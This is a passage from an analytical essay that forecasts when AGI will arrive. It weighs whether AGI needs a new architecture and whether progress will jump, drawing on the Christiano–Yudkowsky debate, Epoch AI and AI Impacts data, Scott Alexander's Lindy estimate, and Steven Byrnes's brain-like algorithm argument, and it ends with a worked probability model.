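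A reader of the essay *continuing the takeoffs debate* illustrated this with a student who, after years of physics, takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity and learns it very fast because of the mathematics they already know. A graph of the student's ability in algebra would rise suddenly, while a graph of their ability in physics would not. If the student had wanted to learn algebra from the beginning, the algebra graph would have been smoother too.

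Yudkowsky objected that this explains why AI might develop differently from human intelligence but gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress. He argued that evolution produced humans by making small changes to an animal that was good at chimpanzee tasks, so there must be designs where small changes greatly increase ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. That argument is sound, but it doesn't show how common such designs are, or whether developers looking for useful systems would reach one without passing through weaker versions. Christiano's reply is about this last question, so the two arguments are largely compatible.

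*continuing the takeoffs debate* separates the reply into two claims. The first, which it gives a probability of roughly 50%, is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. The second, at roughly 30%, is that people will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. The essay doubts the second claim because researchers can overlook the right idea for years while hardware gets cheaper, then use all that hardware at once when they notice it. In the crossover model, this corresponds to an idea that enters late with a lot of compute.

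The essay also shows how a gradual change could produce steep returns. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes, on average, at the tenth copy. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. Another reader pointed out that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so even if each skill becomes teachable abruptly, the number of teachable skills may grow smoothly.

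Culture also weakens the comparison between human evolution and a change of architecture. AI Impacts doubts that individual humans are so much more intelligent than other apes, and suggests that language and other ways of sharing innovations may explain much of our success. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns enters its culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Other animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, and humans partly escaped that limit. AI developers have no equivalent limit to remove, because they do not erase everything a system has learned after each small change to its design. Yudkowsky himself accepts that much of the later growth in human ability needed no new kind of brain. Human history is therefore partly a case in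 which performance rose rapidly while the design stayed nearly the same.

### Faster progress since 2024

The reasoning models that developers began to release in 2024 differed from earlier models mainly in how they were trained and how much computation they used per answer, and they did not require a new architecture.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress sped up at about the same time. It used four measures:

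- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time;
- an index of mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. It used the logarithms of time horizons, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so the researchers tested how well each curve forecast later results. They fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error on models from the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test.

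Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best forecasts on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For example, if the time horizon of other models doubled every eight months, the time horizon of reasoning models would double every three to four. On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best, and there was no sign of acceleration.

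That is good evidence that progress accelerated in some areas, but it doesn't establish the shape of the acceleration. Several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well on each measure, so the researchers could not settle on a precise growth rate. They also describe their method of ranking the curves as an approximation, not a formal statistical test. Curves that give similar forecasts over six months can differ widely over five years.

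The cause is also uncertain, because longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division between reasoning and other models is not clean. In one amateur analysis of METR's data, the slope changed around April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Such estimates can easily be off by several months, but some models without long chains of reasoning also seem to follow the faster trend.

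The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward the right ones. Progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

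This pattern partly supports Christiano. Abilities improved faster once developers could select for them directly, much as he says happened with human intelligence. But developers had wanted better mathematics and programming all along, and a new way of pursuing that goal still made progress faster than its old trend, without a new architecture.

### How often past technologies jumped

Counting such departures in history might help show how likely they are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* did this by measuring how many years of progress at the past rate each jump equalled, usually extending the past trend as a straight line or an exponential. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a jump robust if it clearly departs from the trend, which excludes many surprises in short or noisy data series.

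Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are an example of how to measure a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a new material raised it from roughly 30 to over 90 kelvin, which would have taken almost 150 years at the old rate. AI Impacts, using more exact values, calculates 140 years.

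The group studied 38 trends.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, 10 years or more | 20 | 16 |
| Robust, 100 years or more | 14 | 12 |

The 14 jumps in the last row came from ten events, because one event can raise several measures. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but this is not the rate for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora. People suggest cases that seem dramatic, so the group treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

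Grace reports that a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, but that such jumps account for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The jumps seem rare because some trends cover long periods in which little happened. For example, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres.

The ten-year threshold also requires a larger jump in a fast-moving field. If a technology improves threefold a year, a ten-year jump is about a 59,000-fold improvement. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, and that trend was based on only two years of results. AI developers could make several important design changes without any of them meeting the threshold.

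Whether progress looks smooth depends as much on the measure as on the technology. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend across 16 measures of product features, such as ship size, but only 0.3, none of them large, across six measures of how well a product did its main job. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on the things people are trying to improve, though six trends are few, and AI Impacts chose its cases because they seemed likely to contain jumps. A language model's input length is arguably a product feature in this sense, and it jumped with Llama 3.1.

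One of Grace's findings counts against the crossover model. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The model predicts that many newcomers will change the rate of progress without a jump. Grace calls the finding a quick observation that needs checking, and the way AI Impacts chose its cases probably left out many newcomers that took over without a jump. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a new design will arrive smoothly just because the transformer more or less did.

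AI Impacts measured only performance, so these counts don't show how often designs broke from earlier ones. Grace leaves open how often a new kind of thing caused the jumps in performance, but her descriptions of the ten largest events allow a rough answer.

| Event | What jumped | Compared with the previous record holder |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | Unclear; the first colossal stone structure in Egypt |
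| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | Much larger ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | New kind: cable instead of ship |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Another cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Larger gun |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | New kind: aircraft instead of ship |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Longer and thinner suspension bridge |
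| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for the weight | New kind: fission instead of chemistry |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | New kind: rocket instead of aircraft |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | Close relative of a material found in 1986 |

Four of the ten were new in kind compared with the previous record holder, and five were larger or modified versions of something that already existed. Even most of the four look gradual compared with their own predecessors. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber, telegraphs already worked on land, and the missile came after years of work on rockets. Only nuclear weapons had no working predecessor of the same kind.

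A count of jumps also misses new designs that performed about as well as the old ones. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment for syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump in progress at reducing American deaths or cases. Among patients who completed treatment, it was apparently not much more effective than the earlier arsenic-based drug, though it was far less unpleasant. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, although their explosive power per unit of weight was an advance equal to about seven thousand years of earlier progress.

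With superconductors, the break in design came a year before the largest jump in performance. Until 1986, the record holders were metals and alloys, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. That year, researchers found it at about that temperature in a ceramic, a kind of material nobody had expected to work. The discovery was equal to 26 years of progress. In 1987, researchers tried a variation on the same ceramic and made a jump equal to 140 years of progress.

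## Turning the two questions into a forecast

Whether AGI develops from today's designs affects how much of today's equipment and knowledge will still be useful. If AGI turns out to be a modified language model, the companies that lead now can probably build it in the data centres they already own, and safety researchers can practise on the models that precede it. If it needs a different design, forecasters also have to estimate when somebody will invent one, and some current policies may stop working. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that most proposals for governing AI rely on controlling computer hardware. Those proposals assume that powerful AI will continue to need a lot of hardware.

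Whether performance improves smoothly affects whether forecasters can extend a trend, how much warning people will get, and how fast AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it (the takeoff speed). But smooth progress can be very fast. If ability doubles every year and AGI lies at 16 times the present level, it is four years away. If AI systems then speed up AI research until ability doubles every month, the same distance takes four months, though no single step is larger than before. Forethought makes this point about its own scenario, in which ordinary improvements feed back into research and dangerous abilities appear very suddenly without a jump. Warning time therefore depends on the remaining distance and the rate of progress, as well as on whether there is a jump.

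### How much faster would progress have to become?

Ruthenis predicted that someone would find a new approach, probably in the 2030s, and that catastrophe would follow within a year. A commenter on Ruthenis's post replied with an argument about slopes. The commenter was apparently Thomas Kwa, since the argument builds on Kwa's remark about the perplexity graph.

If the invention comes in 2033, eight years after the post, progress would have to become about 8 times as fast for the following year to match the previous eight. But on a graph by Epoch AI, the slope of the best loss changed less than 2-fold when transformers replaced LSTMs. Kwa thought it more likely that someone would invent a moderately different architecture in 2027, that it would overtake transformers in 2029, and that progress would then become 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

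The two forecasts can give nearly the same date for AGI. For example, AGI might require 16 years of progress at the ordinary rate after 2025. In Ruthenis's forecast, a new design arrives in 2033, halfway through, and makes progress eight times faster, so the remaining eight years' worth takes one year and AGI arrives in 2034. In Kwa's forecast, the new design arrives in 2029 and doubles the rate, so the remaining 12 years' worth takes six years and AGI arrives in 2035. People would have one year to react to the new design before AGI in Ruthenis's forecast, but six in Kwa's.

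The scaling exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured support Kwa's figure. They imply that, for the same growth in compute, the removable part of the loss falls about 1.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale for a transformer as for an LSTM. However, this is only one change of architecture, judged on one measure. Reasoning models brought a larger increase in speed without a new architecture, and jet-propelled vehicles brought a far larger one in the land speed record. A factor of 2 is therefore a fair starting guess, but the increase could be larger.

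The factor of 8 is also uncertain, because it depends on how far away AGI is when the invention arrives. If two years of ordinary progress remain, doubling the rate would cover them in one. Ruthenis could also reply that loss doesn't measure the distance to general intelligence, so its slope is weak evidence about a design that finally makes progress toward it. He declined to argue from past technologies and preferred to reason directly about how such a system would work.

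Kwa gave even odds that another large architectural innovation would change only the slope, and thought that any jump might be quite small.

### How long until the next paradigm?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm from the time since the last comparable advance. When he wrote, nine years had passed since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He concludes that there is a 25% chance of another advance as large as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within five.

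His figures follow from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. Suppose that the last advance came a years ago and the next will come T years from now. If the present is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval between them, the elapsed fraction a/(a + T) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds t years when this fraction is below a/(a + t), so

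P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t)

The chance that the advance comes within t years is t/(a + t). It reaches one quarter at t = a/3 and one half at t = a. If a = 9, the chance reaches one quarter after 3 years. If a = 16, that takes 5⅓ years, which Alexander rounds to 5.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance one takes as the model. The table uses dates from Alexander's own list of landmarks.

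| Latest advance of the required size | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5⅓ years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (an early fully connected network), 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Someone who thinks AGI needs only another training method should use the top row, and someone who thinks the field went wrong in the 1960s should use the bottom one. They can't use the rule to work out who is right. Alexander argues against the bottom row, saying that AGI will very likely use a neural network because the human brain is one.

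The rule also assumes we are asking at a random moment in the interval, so it forecasts poorly just after an advance. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of another advance of that size by 2026. Alexander's list shows none. Each year without such an advance also delays by two years the date when the chance reaches 50%, from 2035 if one asks in 2026 to 2037 if one asks in 2027.

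Assuming that advances arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and counting from the latest one, gives the same formula. Starting in 1967 instead, and counting deep learning and the transformer as two further advances, gives a chance of (59/(59 + t))³ that no new advance arrives within t years. The chance of a new advance reaches 25% after about six years and 50% after about fifteen. But the gaps between past advances were 43 and 7 years, which don't suggest a constant rate. Alexander expects the larger number of researchers, and later AI researchers, to shorten the wait further.

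A reader of Ruthenis's post pointed out that AGI might need more than one breakthrough. Under the random-arrival assumption with a = 9, the chance of at least two such advances within t years is (t/(9 + t))², which reaches 25% only after nine years and 50% after almost 22. A large advance may also not be the one AGI needs. Alexander makes a good case that AGI may not be safely distant even if LLMs are a dead end, but his quartiles depend on the assumption that one advance of the chosen size is enough.

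Alexander also claims, based on how laboratories behave, that a new paradigm would leave the pace of progress unchanged. Laboratories won't risk much on alternatives while scaling works. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had, and then renewed progress. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to building up compute, which could now be available for a new paradigm almost at once.

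This is plausible for designs close to today's, since developers can already convert trained transformers into partly recurrent models, but less so for more distant designs. Neural translators needed about two years to get from their weak results of 2014 to Google's system. If laboratories neglect alternatives until scaling fails, they would still have most of that kind of work to do, and the stall could last for years. The ready supply of compute also makes a smooth continuation less likely, because in the crossover model a newcomer that suddenly receives far more compute can jump well past the incumbent.

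### A different kind of learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects a break in both design and performance at the same time. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that LLMs will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm more like the brain's, probably within 5 to 25 years.

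His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He regards it as a roughly uniform learning algorithm described by a fairly small genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and computers. He infers that a fairly simple algorithm can learn nearly anything and that AI researchers haven't found it yet.

The performance break follows from how the two kinds of system learn. LLMs become useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Such a program needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player, but very little more to become much better than any human.

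Such a system would look unimpressive on public tests while researchers did most of the hard work. Byrnes guesses that once it became clearly relevant to AGI, it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs gradually take over AI research. In October 2027 of that scenario, 330,000 automated researchers think at 57 times human speed and do about 1.6 million person-years of work in one month.

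Byrnes estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years or less, and it might happen within a single training run. He also expects the system to run, and even train, on something like one gaming graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups could build it once they knew how. Governments would then gain little from knowing where the large data centres were. Tests before release would also be less reliable, because a system that learns continually might fail a test and work out the answer later.

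A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that many of Christiano's arguments for gradual progress apply to any paradigm, not just LLMs. People usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one, so a system that learns continually would probably learn badly at first. Others would notice and invest in it, and the useful but limited versions would give some warning. Byrnes replies that this argument depends on a specific bottleneck, and he can't think of one that would let the new system do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments.

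That reply doesn't justify a range as low as 0 to 30 person-years. AlphaZero had exact rules and an unambiguous winner at the end of every game, and it could easily play millions of games. Running a company or a scientific project offers none of these, so getting useful feedback could be the bottleneck. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier, though he lists a few, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He later cited his own *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* as further support. He argues that much of the long series of improvements to LLMs comes from their dependence on data and compute, and that a brain-like system would not need such a series. This removes one reason to expect slow progress, but it isn't evidence that the simple algorithm exists.

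#### Could a language model learn continually?

Byrnes's case for a new design rests partly on continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while in use. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposes training an LLM on text with everything related to linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks as input. He predicts the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

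His reason is that the ideas build on one another. A person can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. A student's brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. An LLM's weights stay fixed, and it has only a limited number of layers to process all the new ideas before it writes each token. He argues that writing notes for itself doesn't help, because it has to process them with the same fixed weights.

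Another participant replied that the notes do help. A model can spend many layers reaching an insight, write it down in simple words, and then read it with its first few layers when producing later tokens. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit it. He agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought larger ones might pass. He also doubted that automating AI research requires learning this deep, since the field's basic concepts are already in the training data.

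One reader who found Byrnes convincing suggested a small change to the transformer: letting its first layer read the last layer's output from the previous token. This adds only one connection, but it would remove the limit on how many steps of processing can build on one another without passing through written text. It would also bring back the slow, step-by-step training of the LSTM. So even if Byrnes is right about the limit, the fix might be a small change that requires a lot of compute.

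Others doubt that such a change is necessary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long inputs and good external memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents recent research as a sign that LLMs may soon be able to update their weights in use, which would shorten the path to AGI. If either is right, what looks like the strongest reason for a new kind of design would disappear without one. The linear algebra experiment would help settle the matter, and it should be affordable at a modest scale.

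### How Ruthenis's predictions have fared

In March 2025, Ruthenis made predictions that people can now partly check. He was about 80% confident in the overall picture and expected the alternatives to look untenable by the end of that year.

He made an exception for mathematics. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2025, though he thought it might take years. But he did not expect mathematics to be "solved" through longer chains of reasoning. If that happened, he wrote, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions".

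*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest level, which Epoch AI added after he wrote, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes results that go well beyond test questions, though OpenAI warns that those without formally checked proofs could contain errors. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) also finds a clear change in the rate of mathematical discovery.

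Ruthenis never said what would count as solving mathematics. Byrnes thinks the missing part is new concepts. He wrote earlier in 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not produced useful new ways of thinking about problems. Such predictions are hard to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how its author predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026, decided in the middle of the year that this was clearly wrong, and then found it more ambiguous on closer inspection. Mathematics isn't solved in any strict sense, but AI has made enough progress that Ruthenis's exception may well apply.

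Ruthenis's predictions about long tasks have done worse. He thought that LLMs were still about as bad at staying on track as in the days of GPT-3.5, and that more training would extend the length of their tasks only slightly, at a steeply rising cost. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models when he wrote, at 60 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and Ruthenis had objected that its tasks are tidier than real work. Still, an increase of at least 16-fold in little over a year is far more than he predicted. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), a METR researcher who made forecasts of software ability in January 2026 found them much too conservative within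 weeks.

He was more accurate in predicting that reinforcement learning would help mainly where a computer can check the answer. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in mathematics and programming. But METR found no comparable acceleration in the records for training small networks quickly, including the NanoGPT speedrun, even though anyone can check those records by running the code. METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling because AI systems contributed to some of the records.

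Ruthenis's main prediction, that known methods won't produce AGI, is not due until the 2030s. He doesn't seem to have published a scored review of his predictions. In a later comment he described *AI 2027* as the default expectation in certain well-informed circles, without endorsing that scenario or withdrawing his own.

These results count against an early stall, but they are weak evidence on whether AGI needs a new architecture, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the models' full designs. If the models are ordinary transformers, known methods went further than Ruthenis expected, but if one of them contains an important new mechanism, its success could support his view that something had to change. An open model that reached the same results some months later would be a better test, much as DeepSeek's R1 caught up with the closed models of its time.

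### A worked forecast

This forecast starts in October 2026 and assumes AGI arrives on a single date. All its inputs are illustrative placeholders for readers' own estimates.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that AGI needs a break in design. Suppose also that the chance of a jump in performance is 10% without such a break and 30% with one. Multiplying these gives the probabilities of the four combinations introduced at the beginning.

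| Design | Performance | Probability | Years until AGI | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Smooth | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | Anywhere from 2 to 14 | 4 years |
| Smooth | Jump | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | Anywhere from 2 to 11 | 1 year |
| Broken | Smooth | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | Wait for the invention, plus 4 | 2 years |
| Broken | Jump | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | Wait for the invention, plus 1 | 6 months |

In the top two rows, every date in the range is equally likely. The jump is worth three years of progress, so it brings the latest date forward from 14 years to 11. In the bottom two rows, the wait follows Alexander's rule with a = 9.

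The warning times assume that people start preparing seriously when AGI is four years away at today's rate of progress, and that any jump comes after that. If the jump is worth J years of progress and progress then becomes s times as fast, the warning time is (4 − J)/s. J is 3 with a jump and 0 without one. s is 2 after a break in design, which is the upper end of Kwa's range, and 1 otherwise. If AGI is already less than four years away, the warning in the top row is shorter.

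The chance of AGI within t years is the sum of the four cases, each weighted by its probability. For t between 4 and 11, it is

0.54·(t − 2)/12 + 0.06·(t − 2)/9 + 0.28·(t − 4)/(t + 5) + 0.12·(t − 1)/(t + 8)

At t = 8.7 the four terms are about 30%, 4%, 10% and 6%, which add up to 50%, so the median date is the middle of 2035. The same calculation gives a 25% chance by early 2032 and a 75% chance by the middle of 2039. The chance of a year's warning or less is 6% + 12% = 18%.

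The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Median date | 75% chance by | Chance of a year's warning or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2035 | 2039 | 18% |
| Existing designs may take up to 26 years instead of 14 | 2040 | 2047 | 18% |
| 70% chance that AGI needs a break in design, instead of 40% | 2036 | 2046 | 24% |
| Wait based on deep learning (a = 16) instead of the transformer | 2036 | 2040 | 18% |
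| 60% chance of a jump after a break, instead of 30% | 2035 | 2039 | 30% |
| Progress 8 times as fast after a break, instead of twice | 2035 | 2039 | 46% |
| Someone has already invented the necessary design in secret | 2030 | 2035 | 18% |

(The second row also extends the range with a jump, to 23 years. The row with the 8-fold rate shortens the time from invention to AGI by as much as it shortens the warning.)

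The speed-up after a break affects the warning time most. If progress after a new design runs at 8 times the old rate, there are only six months of warning even without a jump, yet the median date moves by less than half a year. Kwa's argument with Ruthenis therefore matters to anyone who has to prepare, even though their dates could be almost the same. Alexander's choice of starting date moves the median by less than a year and doesn't affect the warning time.

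The median date depends most on how long existing designs would need and on whether somebody already has the new one. Changing either assumption moves the median by almost five years. Forecasters can narrow down the first by watching the trends, but outsiders have no good way to find out about a secret design. But the changes in the table are not equally likely, so someone who is confident about the range for existing designs may find that another input matters more.

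The model also treats the two routes as exclusive, but a new design could arrive first even if existing ones would eventually have been enough. AGI would then arrive somewhat earlier than the table suggests. It would arrive later if it required several inventions in succession.
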